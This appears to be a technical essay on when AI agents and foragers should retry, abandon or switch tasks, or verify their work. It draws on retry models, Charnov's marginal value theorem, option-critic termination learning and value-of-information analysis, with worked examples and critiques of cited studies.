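With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, preserving the edits raised the success rate by 3.8 points at the same setting, compared with 1.6 for a clean restart. With Gemma4-31B, the gains were 3.0 and 1.4 points. These results are not directly comparable with Jain and Vedam's, because each new run had a full budget, whereas their restarts had only what was left of the original one. The edit-preserving method also used more tokens than the clean restart, and some of its advantage might disappear if both used the same number.

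### Failed history in the context

Many agents retry without clearing their *context*, the text that the model reads before each action. The failed attempt stays there, and the model may copy its mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this as a chain of T tool calls that must all succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ on every later one. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ at first and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ afterwards, so the chance of success within K attempts is

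$$1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Clearing the context before each retry replaces p₁ with p₀, which raises this probability. Yang states this as a theorem, which is true although the printed proof has a sign reversed. The theorem follows directly from the assumption that a failed attempt makes later ones worse, so it is not evidence that failed attempts have this effect in real agents.

Another of Yang's theorems, which gives an optimal number of calls per attempt for a fixed total budget, appears to be wrong. Its proof optimizes a different expression from the one above, and the resulting point minimizes the success probability used in the proof. In Yang's model, a shorter chain is more likely to succeed and leaves room for more attempts, so the best length is always the shortest possible.

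Yang's empirical analysis relies on one published result for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If attempts were independent and had the same success rate on every task, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang chooses p₁ = 0.113 to match the 81.2%, assumes eight calls per attempt, and concludes that failed history makes each call 7.1 times as likely to fail. Yang reports a fitting error below 0.001, but this is not evidence for the model because it has one free parameter fitted to one data point.

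Task difficulty can explain the same result without any contamination. Suppose Verdent can solve 81.2% of the tasks, each with probability 0.937 per attempt, and can never solve the rest. Clean retries would then give the same two figures. Yang attributes an even larger shortfall to task difficulty in another agent, USEagent, whose five attempts were independent. They solved 49.5% of tasks, whereas the simple calculation gives 86.7%. Verdent's failed attempts also may not have stayed in the context. Yang infers that they did from a description of three consecutive attempts on the same issue.

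A better test is to restart the same failed runs with and without their history. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) did this with agents that had failed a visual puzzle about unscrewing bolts. It reset the puzzle, then either cleared the history, kept it, or replaced the agent's restart summary with a structured account of what had gone wrong and what to try next.

| History given to the new attempt | Same failure again | Average best progress |
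|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 18 | 0.124 |
| Full history | 16 of 18 | 0.089 |
| History with a structured account | 15 of 18 | 0.130 |

The direction fits Yang's assumption, but with 18 attempts in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. The agents' written accounts from an earlier round of the same experiment are more revealing. In all 24, the blame fell on the execution or on what the agent had been able to see. Fifteen included a recommendation to continue or retest the old plan, and none contained a different one. Wang and colleagues had noticed that long summaries similarly tied the new attempt to the old reasoning, so they passed on only the edits.

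Clearing the conversation doesn't help if something else is wrong. On four hard problems, Jain and Vedam cleared it after the agent made three invalid tool calls in a row, but kept the agent's changes to the code. Invalid calls no longer ended the runs, but the agent succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without clearing, and the cost rose by 57%. Wrong edits may have stayed in the code, or the problems may have been too hard.

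Clearing the context can also erase the agent's record of how often it has failed. The agent in the worked example should quit after five failures. If it restarts with no memory of them on a task it can't solve, it will take another five steps and restart again, indefinitely. The program that decides whether to restart therefore has to keep the count of failed attempts outside the context.

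## Leaving a subtask for the next one: the marginal value theorem

Besides restarting a slow task, an agent with other tasks waiting can leave it unfinished and begin the next. The right time to leave depends on how much it could gain from the other tasks. Biologists have studied this choice since the 1970s in animals that feed in patches, such as birds that search one tree and then fly to another. Food in a patch gets harder to find as the animal eats, but the animal eats nothing while travelling. Under Eric Charnov's *marginal value theorem* (1976), the animal should leave when its current rate of gain has fallen to the best long-run average rate it can achieve, including travel time.

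### Deriving the leaving time

Let g(t) be the total gain after t steps in a patch and τ the travel time to the next one. If all patches are alike and the forager always leaves after t steps, its average rate is

$$R(t)=\frac{g(t)}{t+\tau}$$

Differentiating gives

$$R'(t)=\frac{g'(t)-R(t)}{t+\tau}$$

The average therefore rises while the current rate g′(t) is above it and falls once the current rate is below it. Because the patch runs down, g′ keeps falling and the two cross only once. The best leaving time is at the crossing, where

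$$g'(t)=\frac{g(t)}{t+\tau}$$

Suppose g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−0.1t)). The patch holds 10 units. The rate of gain starts at 1 per step and falls by about 10% per step. The condition simplifies to e^(0.1t) = 1 + (t + τ)/10, which has to be solved numerically.

| Travel time | Best time to leave | Gain per patch | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.6 steps | 5.8 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 15.1 steps | 7.8 | 0.22 |

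When the next patch is far away, the forager should take more from this one before leaving. A forager with a travel time of 5 that stayed for 15 steps anyway would average 0.39.

When patches differ, the forager should still leave each one when its current rate falls to the best average rate for the whole environment. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) gives the general derivation. Suppose half of the patches hold only 5 units and travel takes 5 steps. The best average is then 0.33 units per step, and the forager should spend 4 steps in a poor patch and 11 in a rich one. It stays in rich patches longer than the 8.6 steps it spent before because the next patch may be poor.

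### The average rate as the price of time

Researchers have applied the foraging framework to searching for information as well as food, including on the internet and in memory, as Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) note in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*. For an agent with many subtasks and one shared budget of steps, each subtask, such as one bug on a long list, is a patch. The gain is the value of the work done on that subtask, and the travel time is the number of steps needed to switch to another, for example to read a new set of files.

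Each extra step on the current subtask is one the agent can't spend elsewhere, where it would earn the average rate. Economists call this forgone value an *opportunity cost*, and *Performance-gated deliberation* applies the idea to how long an animal should spend on a decision.

The first section's worked example deducted 5 for each step. Suppose instead that steps carry no deduction, but the agent has an endless supply of such tasks and needs two steps to switch between them. If it quits each task after n failures, it earns 50(1 − 0.8ⁿ) per task on average. The best n is again five, and the agent earns about 5.4 per step. Each further step on a failing task therefore forgoes about 5.4 that the agent could earn on other tasks, which is close to the deduction assumed in the first section. If switching takes ten steps, the agent earns only about 2.6 per step and should quit after nine failures.

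If an agent has only one task and its steps are free, it loses nothing by continuing, because it has no other use for the steps. It should therefore keep trying until its budget runs out, however poor its prospects. It would have a reason to quit earlier if, for example, computation cost money or a helper charged less when called early.

A short list of subtasks falls between these cases. Suppose there are ten subtasks with the gain curve above, each switch takes 5 steps (including the switch to the first subtask), and the budget is 200 steps. Switching uses 50 steps, so the agent should spend 15 on each subtask, for a total gain of 78. If it left each subtask after 8.6 steps, it would run out of subtasks with 64 steps unused and a total gain of 58.

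The best time to leave also changes near the end of the budget. An agent that has spent 8.6 steps on a subtask would normally leave, but with fewer than about 7.5 steps left it should stay, because switching would use up most of them. The theorem also assumes that gains from different subtasks add up. If the job has value only when every subtask is finished, leaving one undone may lose all of that value, so the agent should not use the average rate per subtask to decide when to leave.

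### Random and all-or-nothing gains

Charnov assumed a smooth gain curve that the forager knows. Green (2004) objects in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy* that this assumption excludes predators that catch prey one at a time. It also excludes subtasks that yield nothing until they are finished.

Suppose every subtask takes ten steps and yields a reward of 10 on completion, and switching to another takes five steps. The current rate of gain is zero until the last step, so an agent that left whenever its current rate was below the average would abandon every subtask and gain nothing. It should instead compare the average rate over the rest of the visit with the long-run average. After five steps, the remaining work yields 10 over five steps, or 2 per step, well above the long-run average of 10/15 = 0.67, so the agent should continue.

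In 1977 the ecologist Allan Oaten built a model with random finds, in which the forager knows how patches vary but not how good the present one is. The forager should stay if there is any plan for the rest of the visit with

$$\frac{E[\text{further gain}]}{E[\text{further time in the patch}]} > R^{*}$$

where R* is the best possible long-run average. McNamara (1982) wrote the same condition as a difference, the expected further gain minus R* times the expected further time. In this form, it is the comparison between continuing and stopping from the first section, with R* as the cost of a step. The forager doesn't know R* at the outset, so Green's method starts with a guess, finds the best rule for that guess by working backward from the end of the patch, and calculates the average that the rule achieves. The guess is right when the two agree.

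### When a find is a reason to leave

Green applies the method to Lima's 1984 experiment on downy woodpeckers. The birds searched wooden dowels with 24 holes each. In one version, 60% of the dowels were empty and each of the rest had bits of sunflower seed in exactly 12 holes. Green assumes that moving to a new dowel took about as long as searching four holes.

A bird using the best strategy finds 0.303 seeds per unit of time, where one unit is the time it takes to search a hole. The first hole of a new dowel has only a 0.2 chance of containing a seed, so a bird that searched only when this chance exceeded its average rate would never start. Searching is still worthwhile because finding a seed proves that the dowel is stocked, which raises the chance for the next hole to 11/23, or about 0.48.

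Under the best rule, the bird leaves if the first three holes are empty. After two empty holes, the next one contains a seed with probability 0.075. Suppose the bird tries it, leaves if it is empty, and otherwise searches the whole dowel and finds all 12 seeds. It then expects 0.9 seeds in 2.6 units of time, or 0.35 per unit, which is better than the average. After a third empty hole, the same calculation gives 0.26, which is below the average, so the bird should leave.

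Later finds can have the opposite effect. If the first nine holes all contain seeds, only three seeds remain in the other 15. The chance of finding a seed in the next hole is back to 0.2, but the bird has nothing more to learn about the dowel, so it should leave.

| Strategy | Seeds per unit of time |
|---|---|
| Search every dowel completely | 0.171 |
| Leave after three empty holes, otherwise search completely | 0.295 |
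| Best rule | 0.303 |
| Estimate for the real birds | 0.286 |

The real birds left after one empty hole on some visits and after two or more on others, yet Green estimates that they achieved over 94% of the best rate. He concludes that foraging should be judged by the rate it achieves, since behaviour that looks quite different from the optimum can achieve nearly the same rate.

Oaten's forager knows how common rich patches are, but an agent with an unfamiliar list of subtasks has to learn this. Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026), in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, model a forager that learns it from its own finds. If patches are alike, the forager should leave after a set number of finds, because each find means that less remains. If patches differ, it should leave when too long has passed since its last find, because a long gap suggests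 a poor patch. In their model, the second rule becomes better once richness varies by more than about a quarter. An agent looking for bugs should therefore treat each bug it finds as a reason to move on if the files have similar numbers of bugs, but as a reason to keep looking if the numbers vary widely.

Kilpatrick and El Hady also find that a forager must visit more patches to learn what fraction of them are rich, however long it stays in each. A forager that wants this information should leave even rich patches early, especially when the environment is new. These results come from mathematics and simulation. The advantage of modelling the environment depends on roughly correct assumptions about how patches are depleted.

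### Overstaying in animals and people

Animals generally respond to travel time and patch quality in the direction the theorem predicts, but they tend to stay too long. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (Scholey, Apps and Humphries, 2026) reanalysed three experiments. In two of them, 39 and 29 people played computer games, collecting milk or berries from patches that yielded less the longer they stayed. In the third, eight rats pressed a lever for shrinking amounts of sugar water and could move to a new patch by poking their noses into a port and waiting 10 or 30 seconds. In all three, subjects stayed longer in richer patches and in poorer environments, but they also stayed longer than was optimal.

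Other experiments differ on who overstays and when:

- *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* reports overstaying in both male and female rats.
- In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, only the people overstayed, although the experimenters had warned them that trying to find every reward would hurt their score.
- In *Research on re-searching*, people picking berries on a screen left close to the predicted point, with some overstaying.
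- In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, rats stayed too long when travel delays were short but left too early when they were long.

One explanation for staying too long is impatience. Leaving brings nothing until the animal reaches the next patch, so an animal that gives less weight to later rewards will stay longer. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* supports a link between staying too long and impatience in intertemporal choice, the choice between a reward now and a larger one later. But impatience alone can't explain why some rats leave too early when the delay is long, because it would make them stay too long then too.

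*Structure learning as a mechanism of overharvesting* lists two other proposed biases: diminishing marginal utility and an effect of sunk costs. It traces the first to Constantino and Daw (2015), *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*. If ten apples feel less than twice as good as five, a half-empty tree seems more than half as good as a full one.

Overstaying can also be a reasonable response to uncertainty. A forager that doesn't know how rich the other patches are may underestimate what it would gain by leaving, and it may be unable to time its departure precisely. Scholey and colleagues found that each subject's leaving times varied by about 20% to 50% of their average, even for the same type of patch in the same environment, and that this variation did not shrink with practice. They explain it with a model in which the forager becomes more likely to leave as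 the current reward falls.

Imprecise timing makes it sensible to aim late. In the example with a travel time of 5, leaving four steps early lowers the average rate by about 10%, compared with only 4% for leaving four steps late. A forager that misses its target by four steps, equally often early and late, should aim for 9.9 steps instead of 8.6. Its leaving times would vary by about 40% of their average, which is within the range that Scholey and colleagues observed. Variation of this size could therefore justify overstaying, but only by about one step in this example.

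### Overstaying in trained agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1, for every step of delay. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents with four discount factors in a simulated three-dimensional world with two patches. Entering one patch refilled the other. The agents learned to leave a patch before it was empty, and they stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre between patches.

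These agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps past the theorem's optimal leaving time, in visits that lasted about 122 steps. Discounting explained almost all of this. When Wispinski and colleagues calculated the best leaving time for each discount factor, the average difference fell to 0.9 steps, which was not statistically significant. The agents were close to optimal for their objective, which was discounted reward rather than the long-run average rate.

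Wispinski and colleagues note that people and monkeys in laboratory tasks also appear to overstay less when the model allows for discounting or attitudes to risk. But a study of mushroom gatherers in the wild found that they left at about the time the theorem predicts without discounting. It is unclear why people would discount in the laboratory but not in the wild.

Fonseca and colleagues compared three learning algorithms in a two-dimensional game with patches 3 to 9 steps apart. DreamerV2 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of its actions, and uses those predictions to plan. PPO and R2D2 learn without one. DreamerV2 stayed in each patch for close to the optimal time, although it overstayed in at least three of the four layouts. PPO stayed far too long in all four, and its visits were longest where they should have been shortest. R2D2 did not learn the task.

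Discounting probably explains little of DreamerV2's overstaying. Under the game's reward formula, the optimal stay without discounting ranges from about 24 to 40 steps, and DreamerV2's discount factor of 0.995 lengthens it by less than two steps. Discounting had a larger effect on Wispinski and colleagues' agents, partly because their trips between patches took about 58 steps.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute DreamerV2's success to its world model, but their comparison is too small to establish this. They trained each algorithm only three times, for 1.5 million steps, and did not tune the settings. Wispinski and colleagues' agents had no world model but came close to the discounted optimum after 120 million steps. A world model may therefore reduce the experience an agent needs to learn when to leave, without being necessary.

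No published study appears to have tested language-model agents directly against the theorem. Some of these agents persist with a search tool that has stopped working, but that doesn't show how they respond to the value of other work. A test would give an agent many subtasks with known gain curves and vary how long it takes to switch between them, to see whether the agent stays longer when switching takes longer and how far its leaving times are from the optimum.

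## Learned termination in hierarchical reinforcement learning

The foraging agents in the previous section learned when to leave a patch as part of learning how to act. Hierarchical reinforcement learning separates these two problems. A high-level policy picks a sub-policy, such as one for going to the door, and another function determines when that sub-policy ends. The agent can learn this stopping rule too.

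*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave this idea its standard form, the *option*. An option has a start set (the states in which the agent may begin it), a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a termination function β(s), the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s. An option for opening doors might start wherever a door is in view and end once the door is open. When an option ends, the agent picks another. A single action counts as an option that always ends after one step.

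In the basic version, β depends only on the current state. Sutton and colleagues also let it depend on what has happened since the option began, which is necessary for a time limit or a rule such as "stop after five failures".

### Interrupting an option

V(s) is the value of choosing a new option in state s, and Q(s, o) is the value of following option o to its usual end and choosing new options after that. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the agent ends an option whenever Q(s, o) < V(s), its expected payoff doesn't fall from any starting state. The expected payoff rises from every starting state that gives the agent some chance of ending an option early under this rule.

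To see why, suppose the agent uses the interruption rule for its first option only. Nothing changes until it reaches a state where the rule applies, and there it receives V instead of the lower Q. Extending the rule to the second option, then the third, and so on can't lower the payoff either.

In one example, an agent crosses a plane using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. The best plan that follows every option to its end takes 600 steps. Interrupting options lets the agent turn toward the next landmark early and arrive in 474 steps, while the best route without options takes 425. The improvement takes little extra computation because the agent has already calculated Q and V for its original plan.

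The theorem requires exact values for a fixed way of choosing options. It also doesn't guarantee the best stopping times because, like the abstention rule of Davidov and colleagues, it leaves out the option value of waiting. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends the interruption rule to agents that maximize long-run average reward, as Charnov's forager does.

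### How option-critic learns when to stop

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn β by trial and error, together with the options' policies. When the agent arrives in state s′ while following option o, its expected payoff from there is

$$U = (1-\beta)\,Q(s',o) + \beta\,V(s') = Q(s',o) - \beta A(s',o)$$

where A = Q − V is the *advantage* of staying with the option. If Q is 6 and V is 8, the advantage is −2, and raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 raises U from 6.6 to 6.8. Termination should therefore become more likely where the advantage is negative and less likely where it is positive.

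A change in β at one state also affects what happens later. Bacon and colleagues account for this in their termination gradient theorem. If ϑ stands for the adjustable parameters of β, the gradient of the expected discounted reward is

$$-\sum_{s',\,o} w(s',o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',o)$$

The weight w is the discounted frequency with which the agent arrives in s′ while following o. Training moves ϑ a small step in the direction of this gradient, so the method is a gradual version of the interruption rule.

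In a maze of four rooms, the agent learned to end its options mostly near the doorways, although the training objective included nothing about doorways. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent adapted faster than two methods without options.

### Why options shrink to single steps

Bacon and colleagues also found that training tends to shorten options over time. If the agent always picks the option with the highest value, V equals the highest Q. The advantage is then zero for the best option and negative for every other one, so training can raise β but never lower it. If the agent occasionally chooses at random, V is slightly below the highest Q, which gives the best option a small positive advantage and lets training lower its β, but only weakly.

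Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that errors in the estimates make the problem worse. Suppose two options are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. A quarter of the time, the current option looks 2 worse than the other. Its advantage is zero the rest of the time, so the average is −0.5, and training raises β even though switching gains nothing.

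Frequent termination doesn't lower the reward in principle. An agent that chooses the best option at every step can choose the same one again, and single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind optimally. The objective therefore doesn't reward keeping an option for longer than one step. But long options are useful for planning, because they let an agent evaluate a route room by room instead of step by step.

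### A cost for every decision

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, subtract a *deliberation cost* η whenever an option ends. They assume that following an option takes little computation compared with choosing one. Longer options incur the cost less often. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost averages about 0.11η per step for an option that continues with probability 0.9 at each step, compared with η for one that ends at every step.

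The cost replaces A with A + η in the termination gradient. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes η as the margin by which a new option must beat the current one to replace it. A margin of 0.5 would exactly cancel the average push towards termination in the example with noisy estimates.

Without the cost, the termination rate on Atari games quickly rose to 100%. With it, the agent in the maze game Amidar stayed with an option along corridors and ended it at certain intersections. Harb and colleagues tested nine settings that differed in η and in whether the training objective counted only the immediate cost or also future costs.

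| Game | Score without a cost | Score with η = 0.02, immediate cost only | Range over all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 | 285 to 880 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 5,400 | 700 to 8,700 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 | 182 to 430 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 | 0 to 20,100 |

Performance improved in every game with the right value of η, but a poorly chosen value could be worse than having no cost. The effect of η depends on its size relative to the option values, so a cost that suits one game may be far too small or too large for another.

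### Predictable end points

Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid having to choose η by removing reward from the termination objective. They train β to make the state in which an option ends as predictable as possible, while reward still shapes the option's policy. They measure predictability by the entropy of the end state, averaged over all starting points. An option that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that ends equally often in four places has an entropy of 2 bits.

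The derivation assumes that every option can eventually end from any state, since an option that never ends has no end state to predict. It also assumes that changing β doesn't change where options start. The objective doesn't specify which end state to choose, and in practice training favours one the option already visits often.

In the four-room maze, with a goal that moved every 20 episodes, this method learned faster on average than option-critic with a deliberation cost. The options learned by option-critic tended to end either everywhere or nowhere. In a separate test, options with more predictable end points generally made planning faster.

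This suits an option meant to reach a particular place. It is less useful for deciding when to quit, because β no longer depends directly on the option's performance. If the option stops producing any reward, that does not directly cause it to end before its usual end point.

### A cost learned from the options' values

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed η with a cost that depends on the state and the current option. Training this cost to maximize reward would fail, because the cost only ever subtracts from the total and the best cost would be zero. They instead train a predictor to match

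$$\max\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o'\neq o} Q(s,o')\}$$

which is how much the current option is worth above its best alternative. The cost is high when the current option is clearly the best and zero when another is at least as good.

They compared the methods in the four-room maze, with ten training runs per method. The duration-based cost in the table puts less pressure on an option the longer the option lasts.

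| Method | Steps to the goal | Times an option ended | Changes of option | Average steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Duration-based cost | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Learned cost | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The duration-based cost produced by far the longest options and the slowest trips, so persistence alone is a poor measure of success. In the second task, agents guided a ball through a maze. After the goal moved, agents with the learned cost succeeded in 52% of their first ten episodes, compared with 18% for a fixed cost. Results varied widely between training runs, and the difference is only a little over two standard errors. Ammoura and colleagues didn't test plain option-critic on the ball task, so that experiment can't show whether the learned cost is better than no cost.

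It is also unclear why the learned cost should help. If the estimates are exact and the agent always picks the best option, the cost makes it keep an option until it is no longer the best, just as an agent that chose again at every step would. The improvement must therefore come from the cost's effect on exploration or on learning from imperfect estimates.

### Whether learned termination can help at all

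In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) argue that a termination function trained only to maximize reward cannot help. They analyse the rule that they say the termination gradient moves towards, which continues an option if Q(s, o) > V(s) and ends it if Q(s, o) ≤ V(s).

Their first result assumes that the agent uses the same estimates to choose options and to decide when to end them, and that V is the value of the best option. No option can then be worth more than V, so the rule ends every option after one step, as if β were fixed at 1. If the rule continued options on ties instead, β would be 0 for the best option, but the agent would still follow the best option at every step.

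The second result covers an agent that explores when it chooses options but not when it decides whether to end them. When choosing, it adds a bonus to the estimates of options it has rarely tried. In Liu and Jing's example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad one always gives 1/2. The agent tries each option twice. With probability 1/16, the good option gives 0 both times, so its estimate is 0. The bonus eventually leads the agent to propose the good option again, but the termination rule compares the estimates without the bonus, 1/2 and 0, so the agent keeps the bad option forever.

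This loses 1/4 per step, so the expected loss after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64. With β fixed at 1, the loss is at most about 64 ln T + 2.1. The first bound exceeds the second only after about 44,000 steps, so the theorem mainly concerns the long run, and it describes a worst case. In another example, where the current option is already the best, the termination rule does better because it prevents needless exploration.

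By the third theorem, an agent with β fixed at 1 is equivalent to an ordinary agent that chooses among pairs of options and actions, so a known guarantee applies to it: its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The guarantee requires a finite number of states, episodes of fixed length, known rewards and a particular algorithm that learns a model of the environment. Option-critic doesn't use that algorithm, and it explores by occasional random choices instead of bonuses, so neither the second nor the third theorem describes it exactly.

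These results don't contradict the interruption theorem, which assumes exact values and compares interruption with following options to their end. Liu and Jing compare interruption with choosing again at every step.

They also trained option-critic in the four-room maze 350 times with learned termination and 350 times without it. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when every step was penalized and learning was switched off for the test.

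| Number of options | Learned termination | New choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 963 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 |

The differences between the columns are within the margin of error. Adding options helped greatly, but it helped just as much when every option lasted only one step. Liu and Jing trace the benefit to a fault in how the options' own policies learn. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 60% of states, and with more options, they were less likely to all be stuck in the same state. In a version of the maze with a reward only at the goal, adding exploration within a single option cut its average from 307 steps to 55.

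During training in that version, learned termination with two options reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24%, depending on how unpredictable movement was. With eight options, it increased the number by 11% to 37%. The reduction doesn't fit the claim that learned termination contributes nothing, but the increase fits the prediction that it blocks exploration.

### When switching has a real cost

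Liu and Jing's theorems cover only termination rules trained on reward alone. If every choice subtracts η from the reward, ending the best option and choosing it again loses η for no gain, so continuing is strictly better. The agent should switch only if another option is worth at least η more. Liu and Jing call such penalties stopgaps. That is fair if η is only meant to lengthen options, but if choosing takes time or money, an objective that omits this is wrong.

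Saving computation is a reason to persist with an option only if deciding whether to stop takes less computation than choosing again. An agent that calculates the value of every option before ending the current one has already done most of the computation needed to choose. In Harb and colleagues' Atari agent, a single network produced both the termination probabilities and the option values, so choosing again took almost no extra computation. The computational case for persisting is stronger for an agent that chooses options by running a slow simulation and uses a small network to calculate the termination probability, β.

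Harb and colleagues also mention that an agent with a limited communication channel can send the name of an option once instead of describing every action. Switching options may also take time, like travel between patches. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) uses option-critic for models that route their input to a few of many sub-networks. Keeping the same sub-networks for longer would be worthwhile if loading new ones were slow.

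### Ending an option without quitting the task

An option ends when the run ends, but it can also end earlier, in which case the run continues and control returns to the policy that chooses the next option. Learned termination therefore compares ways of continuing the task, and it can't lead the agent to give up unless giving up is among the choices.

Suppose an agent has two methods for a task. Neither is likely to succeed, so their expected values from the current state are −1 and −3. Option-critic would learn to switch from the second method to the first, then continue with the first despite its expected loss. If the designer adds an option that ends the run for a fallback value of 0, the state's value V rises to 0 and the agent has a reason to abandon both methods. An option for asking for help would work the same way.

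A deliberation cost can undo this. If the deliberation cost of ending an option is 2, quitting is worth −2 and the agent should continue with the first method. A designer who uses η only to lengthen options should therefore not apply it to quitting or asking for help, or the agent will persist with tasks it should abandon.

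## Whether to check the work before declaring it finished

In the first section's worked example, success ended the run, so the agent always knew when it had succeeded. An agent that has written a program or a report usually has to judge whether the work is right. It can submit the work, redo it, or check it first. In the section on sequential tests, the agent gathered evidence just by working, but a check takes extra time or money, which the agent has to weigh against the value of the check's result.

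### The value of perfect and imperfect information

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that its work is correct. Submitting correct work is worth 100, submitting incorrect work is worth −100, and reworking is worth 40 on average. Submitting at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, which is more than reworking, so with no further information the agent should submit.

Ronald Howard analysed such choices in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown before the decision. The *value of perfect information* is the resulting rise in expected payoff. In the example, an agent that knew whether its work was right would submit right work for 100 and rework wrong work for 40, giving an expected payoff of 88. This is 28 more than without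 the information, so no check of this work can be worth more than 28.

Real checks make mistakes. If u(a) is the payoff of action a and o is the result of a check, the value of the check before its cost is

$$E_o\big[\max_a E[u(a)\mid o]\big]-\max_a E[u(a)]$$

Suppose a test passes 95% of right work and 30% of wrong work.

| Result | Probability | Chance that the work is right | Value of submitting | Value of reworking |
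|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.82 | 92.7% | 85.4 | 40 |
| Fail | 0.18 | 22.2% | −55.6 | 40 |

The agent should submit after a pass and rework after a failure. This policy has an expected value of 0.82 × 85.4 + 0.18 × 40 = 77.2, so the test adds 17.2 before its cost is subtracted.

If the agent submitted whatever the result, its average payoff would still be 60. All of the 17.2 comes from cases where a failed check makes the agent rework. A check can change which action the agent takes, but it can't change the average loss from a fixed action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a program that scored checks by how much they lower the expected loss of a fixed action would never run one.

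For this agent, the value of any check it acts on is 28d − 48f, where d is the share of wrong work that the check rejects and f is the share of right work that it rejects. The first term is the gain from reworking wrong work, 140 per case. The second is the loss from reworking right work. This loss is only 60 per case, but its coefficient is larger because right work is four times as common. If the total is negative, the agent should ignore the check's result, and the check is worth zero.

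Submitting beats reworking only when the work has more than a 70% chance of being right. A test can also change that decision only if the agent's initial confidence is between 42% and 97%. Above that range, the chance stays over 70% even after a failed test, and below it, a pass isn't enough to reach 70%. In either case the agent shouldn't run the test, even if it takes no resources.

Whether to check also depends on the stakes. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. The agent may sensibly use the address unchecked for some printed documents but confirm it before sending something valuable, even though the memory is equally reliable in both cases. They prove that, for an imperfect check that uses a suitable amount of resources, the best choice changes as the loss from an error grows, from acting at once, to checking, to declining without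 a check.

The same happens in the example if the test costs 5 and the 40 is a fixed payment for handing the work over. The agent should submit untested if wrong work loses less than about 13, test if it loses between 13 and 637, and hand over untested if it loses more. Above 637, even work that passes is too risky to submit, because 7.3% of it is wrong. A perfect test at the same price would still be worth running no matter how large the loss.

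Howard's example shows that the value of learning a quantity isn't proportional to how uncertain it is. A company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is anywhere from 0 to 2. Learning the cost adds 1/96 to expected profit, while learning the rival bid adds 27/96, although its range is only twice as wide. Knowing the rival bid lets the company decide whether it wins, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it see which contracts to avoid.

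### Tests that share the agent's misunderstanding

Now suppose the test passes 95% of right work and 95% of wrong work. The chance that the work is right stays at 80% whatever the result, so the agent should submit either way. An agent that reworked after every failure would do 1 point worse on average than one with no test.

When an agent writes its own test, the test can easily contain the same mistake as the program. If the agent has misread the task, it may write a program that produces the wrong result and a test that checks for the same wrong result, so the program passes.

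Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models write programs for three sets of Python tasks and kept faulty programs that failed at most half of the reference tests. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not appear to remove the difference.

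Assuming such tests also reject 5% of correct work, they would be worth 1.5 in the example when written after the code and 4.6 when written before it. Both detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose, for each task, the fault that the fewest reference tests exposed. Comparing the two rates is more informative than looking at either alone, and the comparison favours writing the tests first.

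Some tests mislead an agent about whether its code is correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, 3.84% of the tests encoded the buggy behavior as correct and only 2.98% exposed the bug. A test of the first kind can reject a correct program, so an agent that trusts it may break working code.

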